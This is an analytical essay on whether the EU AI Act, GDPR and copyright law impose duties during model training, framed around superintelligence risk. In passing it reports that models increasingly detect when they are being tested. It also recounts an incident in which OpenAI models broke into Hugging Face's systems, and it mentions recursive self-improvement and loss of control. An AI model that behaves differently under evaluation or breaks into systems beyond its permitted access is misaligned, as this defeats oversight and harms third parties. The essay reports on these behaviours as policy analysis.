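# How far EU AI law reaches into training, and why training-stage rules for superintelligence are hard to design

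## How a model is made, and the points at which a law can act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Critics often object that the Act governs the sale and use of AI but not its training. This objection matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. If such a system can do damage while it is still inside the company that trained it, a law that applies only once the system is sold or has customers would come too late. Some critics therefore want training-stage rules, which would impose duties on companies that start, run or continue a training run, whether or not they ever release the model.

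The objection has roots in the Act's history. Uuk (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in April 2021 to regulate AI by the risks of its use rather than by the technology itself. The proposal placed strict duties on tools that screen job applicants, for example, but not on spam filters. Negotiators added duties on the models underlying such tools during talks that ended in December 2023. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, had pointed out the lack of such duties in 2021, and he takes their addition as a sign that the law can adapt. Whether it adapted far enough to reach training depends on what happens before a model is released, and in what order.

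### From plan to release

To make a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time), a developer first decides how big the model will be and how much data it will learn from. It also reserves the compute, which is the amount of calculation the chips will do. Staff collect and clean the data, and at this point they can also remove material, including examples that contain dangerous knowledge (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). There may be smaller experimental runs before the main one. The developer knows roughly how large the main run will be before that run begins, which is useful to lawmakers. The European Commission relies on this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), where it tells developers to estimate their compute in advance.

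Pre-training is the first training run. The model is a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a finished product.

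Post-training shapes that base model's behaviour and skills. Developers may train it further on a narrower set of examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score. The score can reflect human preferences or come from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is correct. Bengio and colleagues call this stage moderately compute-intensive, but report that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. A rule that covered only pre-training would therefore miss a growing share of what makes a model capable.

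Developers can also pause post-training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It used the time to harden its training environments and extend its monitoring.

During and after these stages, testers measure what the model can do and try to provoke it into doing what it should refuse. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI describes attacks by internal and external testers, automated attackers, and repeat trials of attacks that had worked before. Bengio and colleagues find that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous capability. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions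 within a day of its release, and calls testing before deployment "necessary but not sufficient".

Before the model is released to customers, the company's own staff can use it for work such as writing code, running experiments and helping to build the next model. This is called internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer by the research organisation Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. Nothing obliges a company to release a model that it uses internally.

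Release means giving outsiders access to the model. A company can offer an app, provide an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Development continues after release, since companies keep fine-tuning models that customers are already using.

In practice, these stages can overlap. A company can use an early version of a model internally while it is still post-training a later one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the standard sequence of development, deployment and operation so that its advice fits existing standards, but acknowledges that this sequence suits models with fairly distinct phases. AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps with little supervision, make the stages harder to separate. An agent that practises on live software during training is in some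 sense already in use. This makes any law whose duties begin "at deployment" harder to apply, because there may be no clear date on which deployment starts.

### Measuring a training run

Lawmakers who want to single out the largest models usually count arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of these steps. A simple formula gives a good estimate:

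C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 goes back to Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). As a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The algorithm then works backwards from the error, which takes about twice as many operations. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth data, explains that this backward pass involves two calculations. One traces the error back to the inputs of each layer, so that the layer before can be corrected too, and the other finds how the error depends on the weights. Each takes 2 operations per parameter, which together with the 2 from the forward pass makes 6. The same count applies to the weight updates in reinforcement learning, and *Scaling Behaviors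 of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) adds it up step by step.

The formula leaves out part of the computation used for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens in a text to one another. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that attention typically used less than 10% of the total computation for the models it analysed. Some models send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N should count only the active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token.

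Take, then, a model with 500 billion active parameters, which a company outside the EU trains on 20 trillion tokens. Call it the example model. Its training compute is

C ≈ 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This figure is six times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Above that threshold, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and so belongs in its strictest class. The figure covers only the pass through the training data, and reinforcement learning would add to it.

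The European Commission accepts this formula for some large language models in which every parameter is active. It also accepts an estimate based on hardware use, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve. Its guidelines give an example using Nvidia's H100 chip, assuming it achieves half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second. On those figures, the example model needs about 34 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 20,000 chips. The guidelines allow an error of 30% either way, which would still leave the example model at more than four times the threshold.

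The company can now release the example model in the EU, release it only in other countries, or keep it unreleased for its own research. This choice may affect the model's legal position, even though its abilities on the day training ends are the same in each case.

### A use, a sale or a training run

A legal duty needs a trigger, an event that makes it apply to a particular person or company. For AI, there are three main candidates.

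One possible trigger for a legal duty is use. A speed limit, for example, applies only when someone is driving. The Commission's 2021 proposal worked largely this way, because the strictness of its duties depended on what a system was for. This kind of trigger places duties where a particular harm would arise, but it fits poorly with a model that can serve thousands of purposes, most of them unknown when the developer trains it.

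Another is placing a model on the market, which in EU law means first supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The company can be anywhere, so the EU can reach the developer of the example model, which is based on another continent, if it wants to sell in Europe. The parallel is product approval, which a manufacturer needs before selling a new type of car, however safely any one buyer means to drive. Approval before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gives crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys as examples in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), and argues that the approach is not adequate for AI.

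The remaining point at which a law could act is the training run itself. A rule here would work like a building permit. The owner needs permission before laying the foundations, even for a house that nobody will ever buy or rent, because a collapse can hurt the neighbours and a bad foundation is hard to correct later. But a town issues permits only for land inside its boundary, and the example model is trained outside the EU, so an EU rule on training would need some other way to bind the company.

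If the company releases the example model in the EU, the model meets both a market trigger and a use trigger. If the company releases it only elsewhere, the market trigger does not apply, and a use trigger matters only if the model's use somehow reaches the EU. If the company never releases it, the simplest reading is that neither trigger applies, but lawyers dispute this. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that what they keep in-house is out of scope. A duty triggered by training would apply in all three cases, if the law covers the place where the training happens.

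The event that triggers a duty is easy to confuse with what the duty is about. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This duty is about training, but it applies when a company places the model on the market. Similarly, an authority that approves cars can demand records from the factory but has no say over a factory that sells nothing.

### The argument that EU duties come too late

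The objection can now take a stricter form.

1. EU duties on AI developers depend on someone placing a model on the EU market or using it.
2. A superintelligent system could do serious harm, be stolen, or build more capable successors before its release.
3. A duty that begins only after such an event cannot prevent it.

Therefore EU duties come too late for the danger that a superintelligent system poses.

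Premise 1 is a legal claim. The evidence for or against it comes from the text of the AI Act, the Commission's guidelines, the practice of the authorities and, ultimately, the EU's courts. The premise is about EU duties in general, so it also covers laws that aren't specific to AI, such as those on personal data and copyright. One binding duty that applies to training regardless of any release would be a counterexample. The word "using" in the premise also covers a company that runs its own model for its own research.

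Premise 2 is technical, and its three routes need different evidence. In the first, a system does harm itself before release, which requires it to be able to act beyond the environment in which its developer trains or tests it. There is already some evidence that this can happen. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a model that OpenAI used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role, as Andrš reports from OpenAI's own account. Those models were not superintelligent, so applying this evidence to superintelligence is still an extrapolation. The second route is theft, which requires no misbehaviour from the model. Anyone who copies the file of weights has the model, so the relevant evidence concerns the company's security. The third route, through successors, is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems would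 build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, largely in internal use.

Premise 3 mixes the two kinds of claim, though it looks purely logical. A law that applies only at release can still affect training, because a company that expects those duties may prepare for them early. How much that helps depends on the law's penalties, on whether the company means to release in the EU at all, and on the technical question of whether precautions meant for a future release would also contain the model before then.

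Even a sound argument would show only that there is a gap. Justifying a training-stage rule to fill it also requires showing that the rule could work: that compute or some other measure can identify the dangerous training runs, that "superintelligence" has a definition courts can apply, and that outsiders can check compliance without relying on assurances from a developer or a state.

Laws, bills and treaty drafts differ widely on all this, and four questions make them comparable:

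- What triggers the duty?
- When does the duty begin?
- Who checks compliance?
- Can anyone stop a training run?

What triggers a law and when its duties start are separate questions, because a law might apply only to models that a company intends to sell and still require a notice to the authorities before training ends. An authority may also have the right to see documents but no power to halt anything. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, then continued at a smaller scale under stricter controls, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It said it did so to meet its own standards. For a law to bring about such a halt, an authority outside the company would need to know that the run was under way and have the power to stop it.

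## When the EU AI Act's duties begin for a model in training

Premise 1 of the argument above is that EU duties depend on someone placing a model on the EU market or using it. The few AI Act provisions that bear on this premise support different answers. Some limit the Act to models that a company places on the EU market, while others require the company to do things it can only do during training.

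### Rules for uses and rules for models

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has two main parts. The older part deals with AI systems, meaning applications that a company builds around a model, and sorts them by purpose. It prohibits some practices, such as social scoring and manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. It sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, including those that grade exams or screen job applicants. For certain other systems it requires only transparency, so a company must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

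The newer part, Chapter V, covers general-purpose models, which the original design could not sort by purpose. Juijn and Koomen (2024), in *The EU AI Act*, report that lawmakers decided after intense debate to regulate the underlying model instead. The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Every provider must publish a summary of the training content and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers must document the model, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence and it is not a systemic-risk model. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

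Chapter V is the part of the Act relevant to superintelligence. The European Commission says the systemic risks it is meant to address include problems in controlling autonomous models and easier development of chemical or biological weapons. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that Recital 110 also mentions the risk of models training other models.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The original prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models still apply, and the transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Two new prohibitions take effect on 2 December 2026. The high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules.

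### Why the duties attach to the market

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between member states. In Recital 3, the European Parliament and Council warn that diverging national rules on AI could fragment the EU's internal market. The obvious time for a law with that purpose to regulate a product is when it enters the market.

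The lawmakers also modelled the Act on the New Legislative Framework, the common template for EU product law, which covers goods such as toys and machinery. Under this template, a manufacturer designs a product to meet the safety requirements, tests it, keeps records and only then sells it. Much of the work the law requires therefore happens before the sale, although the requirements become binding only with the sale. Similarly, a company that wants to sell a high-risk AI system, such as one that grades exams, has to manage the system's risks and check the quality of its training data, which it can only do during development. If the company abandons the system before anyone uses it, those requirements never apply.

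Another reason was concern for research. Recital 25 states that the Act should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research and development. The lawmakers also expected to learn about models by watching people use them. Recital 111, which appears in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, a law firm's guide to that part of the Act, states that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only after it reaches the market. This approach is reasonable when a model's unexpected capabilities are mild, but a superintelligent model's could first come to light by causing serious harm.

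In 2026, lawmakers kept the same trigger even for some of the most harmful uses of AI. The Omnibus adds prohibitions on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. In Recital 12, the European Parliament and Council limit the prohibitions for providers to placing such systems on the market or putting them into service. They add that the prohibitions should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images and video.

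### The case that training is outside the Act

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union", wherever those providers are based. The Act defines a provider as someone who both develops a model and places it on the market. A company halfway through a training run is developing a model but hasn't placed it on the market, so on a literal reading it isn't a provider yet.

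Article 2(8) is more direct. It excludes any research, testing or development activity on AI systems or models before someone places them on the market or puts them into service. One might suppose that this protects only academic work, but Recital 25 extends it to "product-oriented" research, which is what a company does when it trains a model that it fully intends to sell. (Article 2(6) contains a separate exclusion for AI that serves only scientific research, which matters mainly for models that companies keep in-house.)

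The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also leads to this result. It excludes models that developers use for "research, development or prototyping activities" before placing them on the market. Chapter V covers only general-purpose models, so a model outside the definition cannot be a systemic-risk model, however much compute went into it. On this reading, the example model, with its 6 × 10^25 FLOP, would enter the Act's strictest class only when it is released.

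Recital 97 supports this, stating that the duties on providers of general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market. It adds that when a provider sells its own product with its own model built in, the model counts as placed on the market, so the model duties apply as well.

### The case that duties begin with the training run

Article 52 suggests that at least part of Chapter V applies before a model's release. Under Article 52(1), a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for presuming high-impact capabilities, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". At present, that condition is in practice the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The reason given in Recital 112 is that companies allocate the compute in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

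Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a provider whose compute estimate before pre-training meets the threshold should notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate falls short, the provider should track its compute during and after training in case the total later rises above the threshold. In separate answers to common questions, the Commission states more simply that providers must notify it "when developing a model with systemic risk".

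Article 55, which contains the safety duties for systemic-risk models, also refers to development. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development, and they can hardly reduce those after development is over. They must also secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. A thief can copy weights as soon as they exist, so security that began only at release might come too late. Recital 114 describes risk assessment as continuous over the model's entire lifecycle, and Recital 115 extends cybersecurity over the same period where appropriate.

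Neither recital specifies when the lifecycle begins. In its guidelines, the Commission considers it to begin at the start of the large pre-training run, so smaller experimental runs before that don't count. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The Commission chose this broad approach because developers constantly build new versions from existing ones, for instance by merging the weights of several models, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

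This choice seems to extend the Act to training done after a model's release, though the Commission does not spell this out. Suppose a company releases a model in the EU and then spends six months improving it with reinforcement learning. The Commission's approach treats the improved version as the same model at a later stage. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act only work done before a model reaches the market, so it would seem not to exclude the additional training, even though no customer has access to the new version. Because so much recent progress has come from post-training, this may bring more training within the Act than the starting date does.

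In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, claimed that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, which is close to the position in the guidelines. But she described the danger that month in the language of product law. According to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she warned that fierce competition could lead companies to put insufficiently tested products on the market. She also mentioned incidents in which developers had been unable to control their own services, which is closer to the concern about training.

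### Whether both readings can be right

These statements differ in legal force. The articles are binding law. The recitals, which precede them, help courts interpret the articles but create no duties. The guidelines rank below the recitals. The European Commission acknowledges that they do not bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that disregards them risks enforcement action that it would have to defeat in court. Virkkunen's claim has no legal force, but it indicates how the Commission sees the law.

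The starting date at pre-training and the treatment of all later versions as one model are therefore interpretations in the guidelines. The conflict would remain without the guidelines, because the Act's articles impose duties to give early notice and to address risks from development, but also exclude work before release and define a general-purpose model narrowly.

Article 52 provides for notice in advance, which anyone who thinks the Act begins only at release has to explain. They could argue that the notice concerns models already on the market. For example, a company might release a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, continue to train it, and realise that the total will soon exceed the 10^25 threshold. Advance notice would then have a purpose even if the Act didn't apply to unreleased models. But Recital 112 fits this reading poorly, because it refers to companies allocating compute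 up front and knowing before training is complete whether a model will cross the threshold, which sounds like an ordinary first run.

Article 2(8) is a harder problem for the view that the Act begins with pre-training, and the Commission's guidelines set the start of the lifecycle without discussing that article. One reply is that Article 52 is the more specific rule, and lawyers usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one. This reply works reasonably well for the notice but less well for Article 55, which mentions development as a source of risk without stating when the duty to deal with that risk begins.

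The most natural way to reconcile the provisions is to look at what the company intends to do with the model. In its guidelines, the European Commission addresses companies that are training, or planning to train, a model "with a view to placing it on the market", and in its answers to common questions it asks for notice of systemic-risk models that are to be placed on the EU market. On this reading, a company that intends to sell in the EU would owe duties that begin during development, and one that never sells there might owe none. Pistillo similarly warns against confusing the question of whether the Act covers a model that a company only uses internally with the question of what a company owes before releasing a model that the Act does cover. He cites Article 55 for the second question. He also thinks Article 2(8) arguably excludes research and development before any internal deployment,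 so he doesn't treat training as covered in its own right.

There are still two ways to understand duties that "reach back", and they differ in what an authority could do during training, which is when the duties matter for a superintelligent model. On the product-law version, the duties become binding at release, but a company can meet them only if it did the work earlier. On the Commission's version, they already bind the company during training. If a thief copies the weights in the sixth week of a run because the company neglected its security, the company has already broken the law on the Commission's version. On the product-law version it hasn't yet, and it never will if it cancels the release.

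The Act's text does not settle when these duties begin. The Commission's reading gives more meaning to Articles 52 and 55, while the product-law reading fits better with Article 2(8) and with how EU product law normally works. A court could reasonably uphold the early notice requirement but decline to enforce the safety duties before release.

Basing a duty on intention is also awkward, because a company can change its mind and outsiders have few ways to know what it intended when training began. The Commission sets no test for what counts as training with a view to the EU market. This may matter little for companies that already have millions of European customers because, as Juijn and Koomen note, few large developers will want to give up the world's largest single market. It matters more for a company that hasn't decided whether to release a model, perhaps because the model is unusually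 powerful.

Premise 1 therefore needs a correction. If the Commission is right, duties under the AI Act can depend on a plan to place a model on the EU market as well as on actually placing it there. We have found no duty in the Act that applies to training regardless of what the company intends to do with the model.

### The example model, sold in the EU or only elsewhere

Suppose first that the company behind the example model intends to offer it in the EU and settles its compute budget four weeks before the run begins. It estimates that the run will use 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, stated to the two significant figures the European Commission asks for. It should then notify the Commission within two weeks, which is at least two weeks before training starts. The notice has to include the estimate and the method behind it. At a steady pace, the ten-week run would pass 10^25 FLOP on day 12, about one-sixth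 of the way through. If the two weeks ran only from then, the notice would not be due until day 26, more than a third of the way into the run.

The company can use the notice to argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. It would have to support this with evidence, such as forecasts of the model's benchmark scores, which would be difficult for a model at six times the threshold. It cannot rely on the safeguards it plans to add, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risk. The company's duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the argument.

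The guidelines are less clear about when the safety duties start. In one place, the Commission expects providers to assess risks continuously from the start of pre-training. In another, it says the duties of systemic-risk providers begin when the model meets the condition for being classed as systemic-risk, which could be day 12 for the example model. A careful company would start on day 1 by securing its chips and stored weights, then assess risks throughout the run, and more thoroughly before key decisions. Because the example company is based outside the EU, it would also have to appoint a representative there before release.

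If the company releases the same model only outside the EU, it places nothing on the EU market, so Chapter V requires no notice, and no risk assessment during those ten weeks. The weights may still be as easy to steal as in the first case.

EU law may still apply later. Suppose a Canadian firm builds an office assistant on the model and sells the assistant in the EU. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and the original company to be its provider, unless that company has clearly and unequivocally ruled out distribution and use there, including as part of other firms' products. If it has, the Canadian firm becomes the provider of a model it did not train. That firm can test the model, write documentation from whatever information it receives, or decide not to sell, but it can't supervise a training run that ended months ago. Premise 3 is correct in this case, because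 the duties begin too late to affect training.

The company might also change its plans and enter the EU market a year after training. It would then have duties covering a lifecycle that the Commission considers to have begun a year earlier. The Commission makes some allowances, such as not requiring a provider to retrain a model where that isn't possible, but only for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. A newer model would have to meet the duties in full from its release, even though the company would have no risk assessment from the training period.

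The Act can also apply to one of the company's customers abroad if an EU firm hires that customer to run a high-risk system built on the example model and send back the results. In Recital 22, the European Parliament and Council explain that the Act should cover such a contractor even if nobody sells or uses the system in the EU, so that companies can't avoid the law by moving the work elsewhere. This rule applies to the system and its output, so it doesn't let the EU regulate the earlier training run.

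### No permission to train

The AI Act does not require a company to get permission before training a model. A company may have to notify the European Commission under Article 52 before training starts, and the Commission may respond with a decision, but that decision concerns only whether the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. The company does not have to wait for it, and if the Commission rejects the company's arguments against that classification, the safety duties continue to apply. During training, the Commission "encourages close informal cooperation" with providers, partly so that their models can reach the market on time.

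Regulatory sandboxes come closer to supervised training. In these programmes, national authorities help companies to develop and test AI systems under supervision before release. In Recital 139, the European Parliament and Council state that this supervision should cover training, and that development and testing should be suspended if a significant risk is found and cannot be adequately reduced. But this power to interrupt development applies only to companies that choose to take part, and a company training a frontier model on another continent has no obligation to do so. The programmes exist largely to help smaller firms and others who are unsure what the law requires of them.

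According to Recital 1 of the Act, member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to do so. This would be an obstacle for a member state that wanted to require its own permit for training runs. The recital is not binding in itself, and it refers to systems rather than models, so a national permit might survive a challenge in court. But the EU attached its duties to the point of sale out of concern for the internal market, and the same concern would count against a country that attached its own duties to training.

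## EU data protection and copyright law, which have already acted on training

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 to organisations that process personal data (information about identifiable people). Collecting posts from a social network and training a model on them both count as processing, so a company has duties under the GDPR from the day it starts gathering such data, even if it never releases the model. The law also covers companies outside the EU when they process data to offer goods or services to people in the EU or to monitor their behaviour there.

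EU data protection law already applies to training, which is a problem for premise 1, because that premise ties EU duties to a model's release or use. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can order a company to stop processing personal data. In 2024 the Irish authority got Meta and X to stop training on Europeans' posts without issuing a final order in either case.

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data. AI developers can rarely ask everyone in their training data for consent, so they often rely on legitimate interest instead. To do so, the company must have a real and lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest.

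### Meta's pause and the Cologne ruling

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train a language model on what adults in Europe had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. The DPC supervises Meta for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters is in Ireland. Meta announced that training would begin on 26 June. But after meeting the DPC on 13 June, it postponed the plan until further notice, according to the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *AI training with personal data on Instagram and Facebook* (2024). The next day the DPC (2024) welcomed the pause, which it said followed "intensive engagement" with Meta.

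The pause affected one source of data, and Meta kept releasing large models. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND gives a training compute of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the AI Act's threshold.

Meta came back with a revised plan and a new start date of 27 May 2025. It gave users longer notice and an easier form for objecting, and added measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's outputs (DPC, 2025). The DPC let the training go ahead but required a report on how well the safeguards worked, due in October 2025. That year, the DPC similarly reviewed LinkedIn's plans before the company trained its own models on European members' data, and again raised risks and made recommendations (DPC, 2025).

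A German consumer association sought an injunction against Meta, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it on 23 May 2025, four days before the start date. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest in building an AI assistant adapted to regional customs, and saw no equally effective way of doing so that intruded less on people's privacy. When it weighed this interest against people's privacy, the court accepted that those who posted before June 2024 could not reasonably have expected this use of their posts, but noted that they could still object or make the posts private. People who appeared only in other users' posts had neither option. The court still ruled for Meta, partly because the posts were already public and Meta had taken steps to make individuals harder to identify.

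The Cologne court came close to a much more restrictive result on sensitive data, such as information about health or political views. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the prohibition if the company collects the data together and can't separate it. Any large collection of posts will contain sensitive data. The Cologne court reasoned that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on mass data in the EU, and that lawmakers could not have wanted this because the AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. It therefore held that, for training that doesn't target sensitive data, the prohibition takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal.

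That reasoning is open to challenge. The court made only a summary assessment, as is usual in urgent cases, and could not refer the question to the Court of Justice. heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the judgment is final, but that the parties can still bring full proceedings. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest for AI training, and to tolerate some sensitive data that remains in training sets despite a company's efforts to avoid it. These changes, which would make training easier, are in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI.

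### X and the data behind Grok

X, formerly Twitter, had already started processing European users' public posts to train Grok, an AI tool it offers to paying users, when the DPC intervened. The processing ran from 7 May to 1 August 2024. The DPC claimed that X had refused both to stop the processing and to delay the next version of Grok, according to The Journal's report from the Irish High Court, *Dispute between X and data watchdog over using personal data* (2024).

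The DPC therefore applied to that court under an Irish law that lets it seek an urgent order to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing. The DPC (2024) described this as the first such action by any lead authority in the EU. On 8 August X agreed to suspend its use of the posts. The judge, Leonie Reynolds, remarked that X had not introduced its privacy safeguards until months after the processing began, and that it was training on the data it had collected in the meantime. The DPC reported her remarks in *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings relating to X's AI tool* (2024), where it announced on 4 September that X had made its undertaking permanent.

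X's lawyer told the court that the company had already deleted the data. The DPC had sought much more, an order covering the use of X users' personal data to develop or train any of the company's AI systems. X called the requested orders "draconian" and denied breaking the law. The case ended in an agreement, so the court never ruled on the dispute. The terms reported by The Journal required X to delete about twelve weeks of posts, but not any model already trained on them.

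### What happens to a model trained on unlawful data

On the day the X case ended, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, what should happen to such models. The EDPB answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted in December 2024.

Much depends on whether the trained model contains personal data. A model stores weights rather than documents, but it can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from it or obtaining such data through queries, whether intentionally or not. A company needs documentation to support a claim of anonymity, such as evidence of how the model withstands attempts to extract data.

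Suppose a company unlawfully trains a model on stolen medical records and offers it to customers, and the model can still reveal patients' details. An authority would decide from the circumstances whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful. A second company that deploys the model has to check for itself how the developer obtained the data, and it could hardly plead ignorance if a court had already found that the training broke the law. But if the first company makes the model truly anonymous, the EDPB's view is that the GDPR no longer applies to running it. The unlawful training should then not affect the model's later operation, although the authority can still penalise the company for it.

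Besides fining a company, an authority can temporarily restrict its processing or order it to erase the unlawful part of a dataset. If erasing only that part is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. In deciding, it can consider whether retraining would remedy the breach.

Having to delete a model is a serious threat to a company that has spent months training it, but deletion is a weak protection against a dangerous model because the company can build another. If an authority made the company behind the example model delete it and retrain without Europeans' posts, the new run would take as many chip-hours as the first. The new model would probably be about as capable, unless those posts were unusually important to the first model's skills.

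### Copyright, in Europe and abroad

Copyright law can apply even earlier, because developers copy works when they assemble a dataset. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis. Rightholders can opt out, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website, but the opt-out does not apply to research organisations mining for scientific purposes. A company that ignores such a notice while collecting data in the EU may infringe copyright before training begins.

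Copyright is territorial, however. If a company copies European books on servers in another country, that country's law normally decides whether the copying is allowed. The AI Act is meant to close this gap. Article 53 requires providers to have a copyright policy that includes ways to identify and respect opt-outs, and Recital 106 states that this duty applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that a company shouldn't gain an advantage in the EU by training where copyright rules are weaker.

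Courts might not accept this. The article requires only a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and a provider could argue that that law doesn't cover copying done abroad. The recital supports the wider reading but isn't binding. Even on the wider reading, the duty applies only to companies that enter the EU market, so one that never does can ignore European opt-outs when it trains elsewhere.

Article 53 also requires a public summary of the training content. The Commission's template for it covers the main datasets, the most heavily scraped websites, and any user data, licensed data and synthetic data (data generated by an AI model). The summary can help a publisher decide whether to complain, but the public can learn much less from it about what the model can do.

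GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce. On 11 November 2025, in GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court I ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was reproduction under copyright law, even though the text existed only as values of the models' weights. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because it covers copying for analysis and not the lasting storage of works in a model. The judgment was open to appeal.

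If higher courts agree with the Munich court, copyright law could apply to models trained abroad without relying on Recital 106. A company that hosts a model on a German server would be copying, in Germany, every protected text the model had memorised. But the remedy would apply only to the copied text. A developer could remove the lyrics, train the model not to memorise them, or buy a licence, and in each case keep the model's other abilities.

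Like Company v Google is the first case on generative AI and copyright before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, alleges that Google used its articles to train the Gemini model and in the answers of the chatbot built on it. A Hungarian court referred questions about press publishers' rights to the Court of Justice. The Court's Grand Chamber, which hears particularly important cases, held a hearing on 10 March 2026, according to Chambers' *Hengeler Mueller represents Google in landmark AI copyright case before CJEU*, an account from the side of Google's lawyers. The case raises separate questions about training, the chatbot's output and the exception for text and data mining, so Google could win on one and lose on another. Mondaq's *First ever CJEU case on generative AI and copyright* (July 2025) estimated that a ruling would not come before 2027.

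### Why control over data is not control over capability

Premise 1 is false as written, because the GDPR and copyright law both apply before a model is released. The argument needs a narrower premise: EU duties aimed at dangerous capabilities apply only if a company uses a model, releases it in the EU or plans to do so. The Meta and X cases do not refute this narrower premise, because the DPC was protecting the people whose posts the companies wanted to use.

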